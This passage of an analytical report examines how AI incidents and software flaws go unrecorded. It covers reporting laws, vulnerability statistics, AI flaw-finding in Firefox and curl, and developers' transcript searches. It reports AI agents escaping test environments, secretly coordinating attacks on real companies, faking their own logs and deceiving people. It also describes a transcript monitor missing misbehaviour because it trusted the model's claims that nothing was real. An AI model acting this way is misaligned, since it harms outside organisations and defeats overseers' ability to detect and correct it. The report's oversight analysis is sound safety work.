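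Comparisons between types of agent have the same problem. Harm appears in 8% of the records about simple assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents, but researchers' demonstrations and disclosures dominate the records about assistants. When the curators recalculated the shares for the full registry as though each type of agent had the same mix of sources, they got 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents. The original gap could therefore be almost entirely a result of who reports what. Some of the groups in this calculation contain only one or two records, however, so it doesn't show that autonomy is harmless.

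The registry is more useful for finding kinds of failure that testers have overlooked. It contains 92 safety failures that involved no attacker, such as an agent deleting files on its own. The curators compared this with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents, and found that every test involves an attacker. This comparison reveals a gap in the tests without requiring a failure rate. The curators' employer sells security products for agents, so it has an interest in the subject, but others can easily check this comparison.

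### Why the Hugging Face break-in fell below California's threshold

Laws that require companies to report incidents could raise the share of harms that overseers hear about, but so far they have contributed little. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and through announcements by AI companies, hacked firms and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements.

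California's SB 53 sets a 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The important question is what counts as a critical safety incident.

Arnold and Llerena explain that there are four kinds. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face caused nothing like this. The fourth kind needs no injury, but an incident has to meet several conditions at once:

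- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
- It demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the first condition was debatable because the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which strengthens the case that they were deceptive. The second condition was arguably met too, because OpenAI's evaluation was meant to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, not to see whether agents would escape and attack a real company.

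They considered the third condition the hardest to meet. The financial damage was limited and nobody was hurt, so the connection with mass casualties is indirect. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible damage to some degree, but the law requires a material increase. One could still argue that agents able to break out and attack a company unprompted are exactly what a law on catastrophic risk should cover.

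Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This general reason leaves open which condition the office thought the incident didn't meet.

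The office's reading is defensible, but it shows that the law tends to miss early warnings and cover disasters that the state would have heard about anyway. This is because somebody has to investigate an incident to know whether it involved deception or showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce that information, so it makes little sense to require it before a report.

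The similar break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed didn't trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. California could truthfully have recorded zero critical safety incidents that summer. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

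Outsiders may learn little even when an incident is reported. A report needs to contain hardly more than the date and a short description, and the bill exempts reports from the state's public records law, according to Sidley's copy. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The state therefore gets some information about unreleased models, but only through the companies' own assessments.

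### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect at the start of 2027. Both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident as California. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition. A shorter deadline speeds up reports only of incidents that qualify and that the company has noticed. It would have made no difference during the two months when Anthropic didn't know about the false police tip.

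The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, but the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and began an investigation.

Yet it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report anything. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. The break-in arguably caused none of these. The European Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches in its guidance, but the guidance isn't binding. A company could therefore have made a reasonable legal case for not reporting the break-in.

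The Act has a separate duty for "high-risk" AI systems, which applies to the companies that supply or use them. This could eventually reach some of the everyday harms that the American state laws do not cover. But an amendment in July 2026 postponed this duty until December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's two kinds of report go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them.

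### The US federal steps of autumn 2026

In September 2026, no federal law generally required AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the general rules that might apply. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks. If a company finds alarming behaviour in a test that leaks no data and costs investors nothing, it may not have to tell anyone.

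On October 9, after Anthropic reported that its models had misused government websites, the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced that all AI companies must disclose incidents immediately, calling this "not optional". But Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, found no explanation of how the task force would enforce the demand or punish companies that didn't report. The statement also didn't define an incident, so companies had to decide what to report.

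Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter within a week. According to Hoefer, the task force also asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies that work on technical standards and cybersecurity published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents.

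Of all these definitions, the one in this guidance fits the break-ins best. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance also covers near-misses, events that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident. It excludes cases in which an attacker directed the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page, because the agencies treat these as a different problem.

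The guidance has a broad definition that companies can choose whether to follow, while the binding state laws are narrower. A company can also have good reasons to avoid a broad definition. As Hoefer points out, a candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help someone sue or prosecute it. The task force has since urged agencies to limit liability for companies that report, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This might bring in more reports, but it would also let some companies off lightly.

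Developers can report only what they know about. In November the task force also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks on them, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Victims could reveal attacks that developers may not know about, such as those by people running open-weight models privately.

| Rules | What companies should report | What can still go unreported |
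|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Most incidents without injury; near-misses; smaller developers |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Essentially the same incidents, within 72 hours | The same gaps |
| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Arguably, break-ins that cause no serious harm |
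| EU, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, once the postponed duties apply | Harms outside the legal definition; systems not classed as high-risk |
| White House task force | All "incidents", immediately | Anything a company decides isn't an incident; no stated penalties |
| Federal guidance on agents | Control incidents and near-misses, voluntarily | Anything a company prefers to keep to itself; attacks directed by outsiders |

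## What do known security flaws reveal about the unknown ones?

When a better tool for finding software flaws appears, security researchers can search the same code again and compare the results to see what the earlier search missed. This happened on a large scale in 2025 and 2026, when AI models became good at finding flaws.

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program's design or code that weakens its security. Google calls a vulnerability a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a fix was publicly available. Other researchers use the term for any vulnerability without a public fix, even if no attacker has exploited it.

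A flaw becomes known only if somebody looks in the right place with a tool that can detect it, and then tells others. Ablon and Bogart (2017) note in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* that popular products attract more searchers. They add that fuzzing, which automatically feeds a program huge numbers of inputs to see if it crashes, often finds different flaws than people find by reading the code. A government or criminal group that finds a useful flaw may keep it secret.

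### What does a count of zero-days measure?

Google tracked 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023, according to its annual review, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). Of the 90, 43 were in products for businesses, the highest number and share so far. The review covers only flaws that someone detected and disclosed, so it leaves out any that attackers used all year without anyone noticing.

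Fourteen of the zero-days were in edge devices, such as routers and security appliances, which sit at the boundary between an organisation's network and the internet. Charrier and colleagues think this number is probably too low, because most of these devices lack the detection software that would reveal a break-in. State-sponsored espionage groups seem to favour these devices for the same reason. Edge devices and security appliances accounted for just over half of the zero-day exploitation that Google attributed to such groups. The data on these devices are therefore probably missing not at random, since attackers prefer places where defenders see little.

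Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days, a record low. Charrier and colleagues suggest that browsers have become harder to attack and that attackers have become better at hiding. As with incident reports, we can't tell from the count alone how much each explanation contributes. If the count fell from 16 to eight, attackers might have exploited half as many flaws, or defenders might have noticed half as large a share of those exploited. Thoroughly examining randomly chosen computers could help distinguish between these explanations.

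A count can also rise because investigators did better work. Google tracked nine zero-days in mobile devices in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Attackers often need several flaws for one attack, and each flaw that researchers find is counted separately. Charrier and colleagues say that researchers uncovered more complete sets of these flaws in 2025, whereas in the past they had sometimes found only one flaw from a set.

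### How often do two parties find the same flaw?

Rediscovery studies measure how often someone independently finds a flaw that another party already knows about. The rate matters to governments because they sometimes keep flaws secret for spying, which is riskier for the public if criminals are likely to find the same ones.

Ablon and Bogart, of the research organisation RAND, obtained records from a private group that finds security flaws and writes exploits, which are programs that take advantage of them. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. In the median year, outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the group's stockpile. From 127 of the exploits, Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before the public learns of the flaw behind it.

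*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rates in the records of four open-source products. Overall, 12.7% of 2,679 mostly serious flaws had reports from at least two separate parties.

| Source of the flaws | Number | What counts as rediscovery | Share rediscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private group (Ablon and Bogart) | 207 | An outsider finds and discloses the flaw | 0.87% in 90 days; 5.76% in a year; about 40% over 14 years |
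| Chrome browser (Herr and colleagues) | 1,798 | Two parties report the flaw | 10.8% |
| Firefox browser (Herr and colleagues) | 472 | The same | 14.0% |
| Android (Herr and colleagues) | 352 | The same | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library (Herr and colleagues) | 57 | The same | 3.5% |

Record-keeping explains some of the uncertainty. People have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is out, so Herr and colleagues could observe rediscovery only for a short time. Some projects also failed to record a second finder. Two parties found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, but the project's records list only one. The first version of the study also overcounted rediscoveries by including some duplicates that came from the same person or from Google's automated testing system. When Herr and colleagues checked the records by hand, the rates for Chrome and Firefox fell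 by about three percentage points.

But the main reason for the gap is probably that the studies looked at different flaws. The private group wanted flaws that were useful for attacks, and may have searched in ways that public researchers didn't. Herr and colleagues studied only flaws that somebody had reported to the developer, and a flaw that one person finds and reports is probably easier than average for another to find. Herr and colleagues also cite figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for finding flaws. Researchers rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws reported through Bugcrowd, compared with 28.1% in the next category down. The rediscovery rate for reported flaws therefore isn't a reliable estimate of the rate for flaws that nobody reports.

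The RAND figures are more useful for judging what the public record leaves out. They show that one competent group could hold a stockpile of working exploits for a year and have outsiders disclose only about one in 17 of the underlying flaws. But nobody knows how typical this group was.

Searchers don't pick flaws at random, so the overlap between their finds is not a reliable measure of how many flaws remain. Capture–recapture, a method that biologists use to count wild animals, assumes random picks. Under that assumption, if two searchers rarely find the same flaws in a program, it must have a lot of them. Ablon and Bogart say that low overlap may mean that flaws are plentiful, that they are very hard to find, or both. If they are plentiful, fixing one gives users only modest protection, because an attacker can usually find another.

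Two teams may find mostly the same flaws because they use the same methods, even when many other flaws remain. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, of which fuzzing can reach only 100. Two teams use fuzzing, and each finds 80 of those 100. If they search independently, about 64 of the flaws they find will be the same. Since each team has found 80% of what the other found, they could conclude that they have found nearly everything. But together they have found only about 96 flaws, and about 904 remain. AI evaluators who run similar tests could make the same mistake if they treat agreement about a model's failures as evidence that few others exist.

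### What did AI find in Firefox?

Mozilla, which develops Firefox, had long used fuzzing and manual inspection to look for security flaws, and it also pays outsiders who report them. It fixed roughly 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the number rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, and to 423 in April.

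Some of the flaws were old, including one that had been there for 15 years and another for 20, so Firefox hadn't suddenly become much less safe. The steady rate in 2025 had depended on how fast Mozilla and outside researchers could find flaws, and was a poor measure of how many there were.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found 271 of the flaws that Mozilla fixed in April. Mozilla rated 180 of these as high severity, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. It rated 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Outsiders reported another 41 of the flaws fixed that month, and Mozilla found the remaining 111 through further work with Mythos, other AI models and older techniques such as fuzzing.

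Mozilla usually gives a flaw a high rating based on the type of crash, without building an exploit to check whether an attacker could use it in practice. Attackers also generally have to combine several flaws to get through the browser's layers of defence. The 180 flaws are strong evidence that earlier searches missed a lot, but an attacker couldn't necessarily use each one on its own to break into a computer.

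Readers of the official list of flaws could have missed the scale of this. SecurityWeek noted that the advisory credited Claude with only three CVEs, the standard identifiers for publicly known vulnerabilities, and inferred that many of the 271 flaws were probably less serious. Mozilla later explained that it groups flaws from its own searches together. Three other CVEs in the same release covered a total of 316 flaws, and the three that credited Claude were for separate, earlier reports from Anthropic.

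The new finds seem to have differed from earlier ones more in location than in kind. Several were in the barrier that isolates web pages from the rest of the browser, where Mozilla says fuzzing has great difficulty finding flaws and AI provides much more comprehensive coverage. But SecurityWeek reports that Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws Mozilla had seen. There are few such researchers, and they can't read everything, but AI has made this kind of attention much cheaper.

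Mozilla changed several things at once, which makes it hard to compare the new tools with the older ones. It credits both more capable models and better techniques for directing them, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. The monthly totals don't show how many flaws the older tools would have found with the same extra work. But this doesn't weaken the evidence that hundreds of flaws had survived years of scrutiny.

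Mozilla also learned from the models' failed attempts. Security researchers had previously reported several ways through the barrier that relied on the same design weakness, and Mozilla had changed the design to block all of them. Its logs showed the models repeatedly trying to exploit that weakness and failing. This is better evidence of safety than a lack of reports, because Mozilla could see that capable models had tried.

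### Why did the same model find only one flaw in curl?

The results from curl, a data transfer tool that runs in billions of devices, at first looked very different. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), written by curl's lead developer, describes a scan in May of the tool's roughly 176,000 lines of code. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's security team accepted only one, of low severity. Three of the others were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

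Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, probably including a dozen or more for vulnerabilities. Stenberg reasoned that the early tools had more and easier bugs to find. He also warned that there were more to come.

He was right. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a new release of curl in June fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of which had been in the code for 25 years. The security company Aisle, which uses AI to search code, said it had found six of them and the next most successful AI-powered organisation had found three. Aisle has a commercial interest in this comparison, but the age of the oldest flaw shows that the May scan missed or failed to recognise at least one old vulnerability. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that another 22 awaited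 fixes in October's release.

In November, curl's developers received a much longer list from OSS Scanner, a newer Anthropic service. Stenberg says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that it reported 45 vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs at all, and one report had the problem backwards. In September, the same service had led to the discovery of an error in how curl handled memory, which Stenberg calls one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time. The May scan had reported no vulnerabilities of this kind, so if the error was already in the code, the scan missed it.

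curl had published 188 vulnerabilities in its history by May 2026, and its team had confirmed 81 in 2026 alone by November. These numbers slightly understate the change, because the team raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities during the autumn. Some flaws it dismissed as ordinary bugs in November might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

As with Firefox, most of the errors were familiar. Stenberg wrote in May that AI tools found new instances of known kinds of mistake and that he had seen nothing truly novel. But the tools can make comparisons that older ones couldn't, such as checking the code against its comments or against the technical standards it is meant to follow. They also find problems that no user has run into. Some of these matter very little, because they need combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use.

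The one vulnerability accepted in May was thus a poor guide to how many remained, because it showed how much one scan added to what other tools had already found. Similarly, if an AI developer's new round of safety tests finds little, that is weak evidence that few failures remain, unless the tests can detect the kinds of failure that earlier rounds missed.

### Can testers estimate what they have not found?

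Software testers want to know when they can stop. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) compares fuzzing to a biologist's search for new species. Each test input corresponds to an animal caught at random, and each distinct program behaviour corresponds to a species. The tester wants to know the chance that the next input will reveal a new behaviour.

There is a surprisingly simple estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from codebreaking work in the Second World War. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives the formula in general terms. In Böhme's setting, it is

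chance that the next input reveals something new ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of behaviours that have appeared exactly once.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 random inputs and sees 40 different behaviours, five of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next input will show a new behaviour is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. This works because only the five inputs that produced the one-off behaviours showed something that the other 999 didn't. If the next input comes from the same random process, it should have about the same chance of showing something new.

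Böhme uses this to put a limit on the remaining risk. If none of the 1,000 inputs exposed an error, any input that does expose one must produce a new behaviour. So the chance that the next input exposes an error is at most the chance that it produces a new behaviour, which is about 0.5%.

The 0.5% is the chance that the next input reveals a new flaw, not the number of flaws left. It could come from a single unseen behaviour that one input in 200 triggers, or from 5,000 unseen behaviours that each turn up once in a million inputs. In the second case, another million inputs would reveal about 3,160 of them. A low estimate after a short search is therefore little reassurance when an attacker can search for much longer.

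The estimate also applies only to what the tester's tool can reach. Böhme's *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) states that it covers an attacker who has similar or fewer resources and whose fuzzer is no more efficient than the tester's. In Firefox, a fuzzer might have gone months without finding anything new, and the risk estimated from its results might correctly have been close to zero, while an AI model could still find hundreds of flaws in places the fuzzer seldom reached.

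Another difficulty is that the formula assumes every input comes from the same random process, but good searchers learn from what they find. Many fuzzers, for example, keep any input that produced something new and then try variations on it. Suppose the tester in the example above runs 100 variations on the inputs that produced the five one-off behaviours, and four of these behaviours appear again but nothing new does. Then f₁ is 1 and n is 1,100, so the estimate falls to about 0.09%. But the tester has learned almost nothing about the rest of the program, and the chance that a fresh random input reveals something new is still about 0.5%.

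The bias can also go the other way when a variation opens up a part of the program that the fuzzer had never reached, where nearly every input produces something new. The estimate is then too low for a while, because it still includes the earlier inputs from less productive areas. Once the fuzzer has exhausted the new area, the estimate could be too high, because many of the behaviours there may have appeared only once.

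People adapt as well. Stenberg says that as soon as curl announces a set of fixes, researchers use AI to look for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fixes. This is sensible because similar mistakes often exist, but it creates the kind of feedback that affected the police patrols. Reports cluster around earlier reports, and a formula that assumes random search can't correct for this. Red teams, who attack AI models to find weaknesses, do much the same when they try variations on a prompt that worked. They could still use the Good–Turing estimate if they calculated it only from a separate batch of prompts, drawn at random by a fixed rule. The estimate would then cover only failures that such prompts can trigger and the team can recognise.

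## What did AI developers find when they searched unread test records in 2026?

Developers usually keep transcripts of the tests they run on AI models. The transcripts record the model's actions and often its written reasoning, so evidence of a serious problem can go unnoticed for months if nobody reads them. In July 2026, a widely reported break-in gave developers a reason to go back through their transcripts.

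### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must attack a program through one specified flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked that way, and agents given impossible tasks often looked for ways to cheat.

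OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test would score them.

If Hugging Face hadn't detected the intrusion itself, the evidence might have stayed in OpenAI's files for much longer.

### Anthropic's searches

Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had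 left the test environment, built by the outside testing company Irregular, connected to the internet.

Anthropic already had the evidence but hadn't examined it properly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company's monitoring work had neglected evaluations, especially those run with outside companies. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they happened, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It is unclear whether that sample included any of the runs in question, so the reviews may also have covered some of them and missed the problems.

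When Anthropic published its account on July 30, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity. If Anthropic had waited for complaints, it might have received none.

The July search was also incomplete. Anthropic explained in September that it had relied on an AI agent to search quickly, and that the search had missed a batch of transcripts from tests that turned out to have internet access. Nothing in the search results had indicated that transcripts were missing. Staff found the batch in August only because they were gathering material for METR, an outside organization. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which was older than the first three.

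Anthropic then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity and records from training. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

| Search | What Anthropic searched | What it found | The weak step |
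|---|---|---|---|
| July 23–24 | 141,006 test runs | Three incidents | Nobody had properly examined these records before |
| August | A batch that the July search had missed | A fourth incident | The July frame was incomplete |
| By September 9 | About 481 million transcripts | The same four, and nothing else as severe | Detection, if other incidents looked different |

The last search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked, but four is a small number. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The known incidents may also be easier to find than any that remain, since an earlier search had found three of them and Anthropic knew about all four before the last search began.

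Anthropic detected its model's false tip to Philadelphia police only after publishing these results, which is a reason to doubt that the search was exhaustive. The transcript may not have been among the 481 million searched, the search may have missed it, or Anthropic may have considered it less severe than the four break-ins.

### Why a reviewer can read a transcript and miss the problem

The most serious of the four incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Throughout the run, the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted these statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September, it said it should have been more careful about inferring what Claude believed from what Claude had written.

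Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual results that the model had received during the incident. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly recognised such signs only about 1% of the time. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been explaining away evidence that would have given it a reason to stop.

Automated reviewers can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested a monitor, based on another Claude model, that reads transcripts afterwards. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, apparently because it accepted Mythos 5's claim that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

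A different tool searched the 481 million transcripts, and it did find the Mythos 5 incident. But that search also relied on Claude's judgement, so it may have a similar weakness.

### Why four in 481 million is not a rate of misbehaviour

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, which is roughly 2,600 times lower. The rate fell without Claude becoming any safer between the two searches, because Anthropic had added a huge number of transcripts, and in many of them the model probably had no chance to reach a real organisation.

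The incident rate should be calculated from the number of runs that really had internet access. The 141,006 were runs in which Claude *could* have had it, and Anthropic hasn't published how many did. The four incidents involved seven runs, because four separate runs attacked the same company. The rate depends heavily on how many runs were connected. To use two invented totals, seven runs would be 0.35% of 2,000 connected runs, but 3.5% of 200.

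Even a rate for connected runs would combine very different situations. In three of the four incidents, the model looked elsewhere only after it had failed to reach or break into its intended target. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. A connected model with a solvable task may be much less likely to attack a third party.

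### What happened when Anthropic reran the incidents?

Anthropic also studied how models behave once they are in such a situation. In one kind of experiment, researchers restarted a model partway through an incident and let it continue, sometimes after changing the evidence it could see.

An unreleased research model caused one of the first three incidents. It stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, and in July Anthropic gave this as one reason for cautious optimism. But when researchers restarted the model from that point many times, allowing up to ten more actions each time, it stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. It may therefore have stopped in the original run by luck.

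If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions are closely linked, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

How often Claude Opus 4.7, the model that had attacked one company in four runs, misbehaved depended heavily on small changes in the situation. It acted against the real company in about 69% of unaltered replays. This fell to about 23% when the company's system displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when a message from the operator prohibited it. In the 23%, the model mostly just read information.

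Anthropic also built new simulations in which the model had no permitted way to complete its task. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, 82% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so 31% and 33% of the time.

These percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because the AI system running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models also took severe actions only when they believed at least part of the situation was fake, which in this case it was.

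The 82% doesn't conflict with the tiny raw count, because the two figures answer different questions. The overall frequency of harm is

share of runs with the dangerous conditions × rate of harm under those conditions

The simulations give a rough estimate of how often a model causes serious harm when the conditions arise, but Anthropic says it doesn't know how often they arise in deployment. A model with an 82% rate would cause serious harm in 82 of every 100 million runs if the conditions arose in one run in a million, and in 82 of every 10,000 runs if they arose in one in a hundred.

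The incidents also do not represent ordinary use. They happened in tests that asked models to attack computer systems, and Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking. When it ran the classifiers from its released models on the first three incidents, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the model's turns, and a single flag is enough to end a session.

The tendency also appeared outside hacking tests. In simulated coding tasks that a model could finish only by crossing the limits of its test environment, Mythos 5 tried to cross them about 60% of the time, while Mythos 5.1 almost never did. Anthropic's checks before release hadn't shown that Mythos 5 could behave as badly as it did in the incident.

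### What could METR examine?

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the sample couldn't show what other agents were doing. After METR pointed out the limits of this data, OpenAI searched for any agent that had used the main message board and provided a broader set of transcripts, which brought the total to about 1,300.

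METR then estimated its own coverage, which is unusual. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to an agent in its transcripts. From this it concluded that those agents were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, it had a record of only slightly more than 90% of the activity.

That covers the agents that used the board during the attack very well, but not the rest of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The agents on the board also influenced one another, so the 700 attackers are not independent evidence of what a model would do alone.

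METR was less confident about detection. The transcripts were so long that METR had to delegate most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents overlooked a large amount of data and made other errors, which the investigators didn't notice for some time. METR also found that agents in about 7% of the transcripts had faked parts of their own logs. The examples it found were all small, obvious tests, but it could have missed subtler ones.

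Other limits came from the terms of the investigation. OpenAI set the period under review as June 26 to July 13, which excluded the message boards that agents had been using in training since May and a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how it arose in training. It also couldn't run its own tests on the model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI said it had deactivated. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should look for causes in training and could take weeks or months.

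METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It lasts at least eight weeks, allows employees to share confidential information, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR could therefore check whether there were only four incidents. No report from this investigation seems to be public yet.

### Disclosures by Meta, Google and the UK government's testers

In early August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had also hacked another company during a security test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular ran the test, and Meta blamed a configuration error that gave the model internet access.

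In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, according to Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026). Irregular had also run this test, and The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) attributes the incidents to the same issue that had affected other developers. Google confirmed the incidents only after a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google of keeping them quiet for months, but the delay alone doesn't show when Google learned of them.

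These cases all came from Irregular's tests, so they are weaker evidence about the industry than several unrelated failures would be. But the behaviour wasn't limited to one company's models, since models from three developers attacked real organisations when the tests left them connected to the internet. Nobody has published how many connected runs ended without an attack.

On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a different kind of incident, in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). One agent created fake online identities to pressure somebody into approving malicious code. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and had disabled the developers' safeguards against hacking. It contained the incident within about an hour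 of discovering it, but the activity had already gone on for some time.

OpenAI's disclosure clearly led Anthropic to search its own records. The search found intrusions that neither Anthropic nor the two victims it had reached by then had known about. It is less certain whether OpenAI's disclosure also led to the others. Meta and Google may have searched their own records or may have heard from Irregular.

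### Developers that have reported no search

Anthropic urged other developers to carry out similar reviews, but there seems to be no public list of those that have. METR checked its own tests and reported in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders (METR, 2026). This is more informative than no report, because METR had looked, but it had not yet published the details.

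A developer that has reported nothing may have searched and found nothing, found something and kept it private, or never searched. Outsiders can't tell which, especially since most of these incidents seem to fall below the legal thresholds for reporting. Google did not publicly report any such incident until September, although its models had entered three companies' systems in May.

Disclosures can also be incomplete. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions researchers' claim that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites that the company hadn't disclosed. It adds that few developers could afford a search as large as Anthropic's.

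## Who accepts scrutiny, and how does scrutiny change behaviour?

Anthropic chose to search its test records and publish what it found, and other developers were free not to. Studies of other industries have found that firms that accept scrutiny can be better or worse than the rest. Scrutiny can also change how people behave, so even a representative sample of firms can give a misleading picture.

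### Website seals and chemical plants

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified them for a fee. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined about half a million of the most popular sites to check whether those with seals deserved more trust than the others.

The measure of trustworthiness came from SiteAdvisor, a company that had Edelman on its advisory board. Its software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages sent to that address. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware.

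| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
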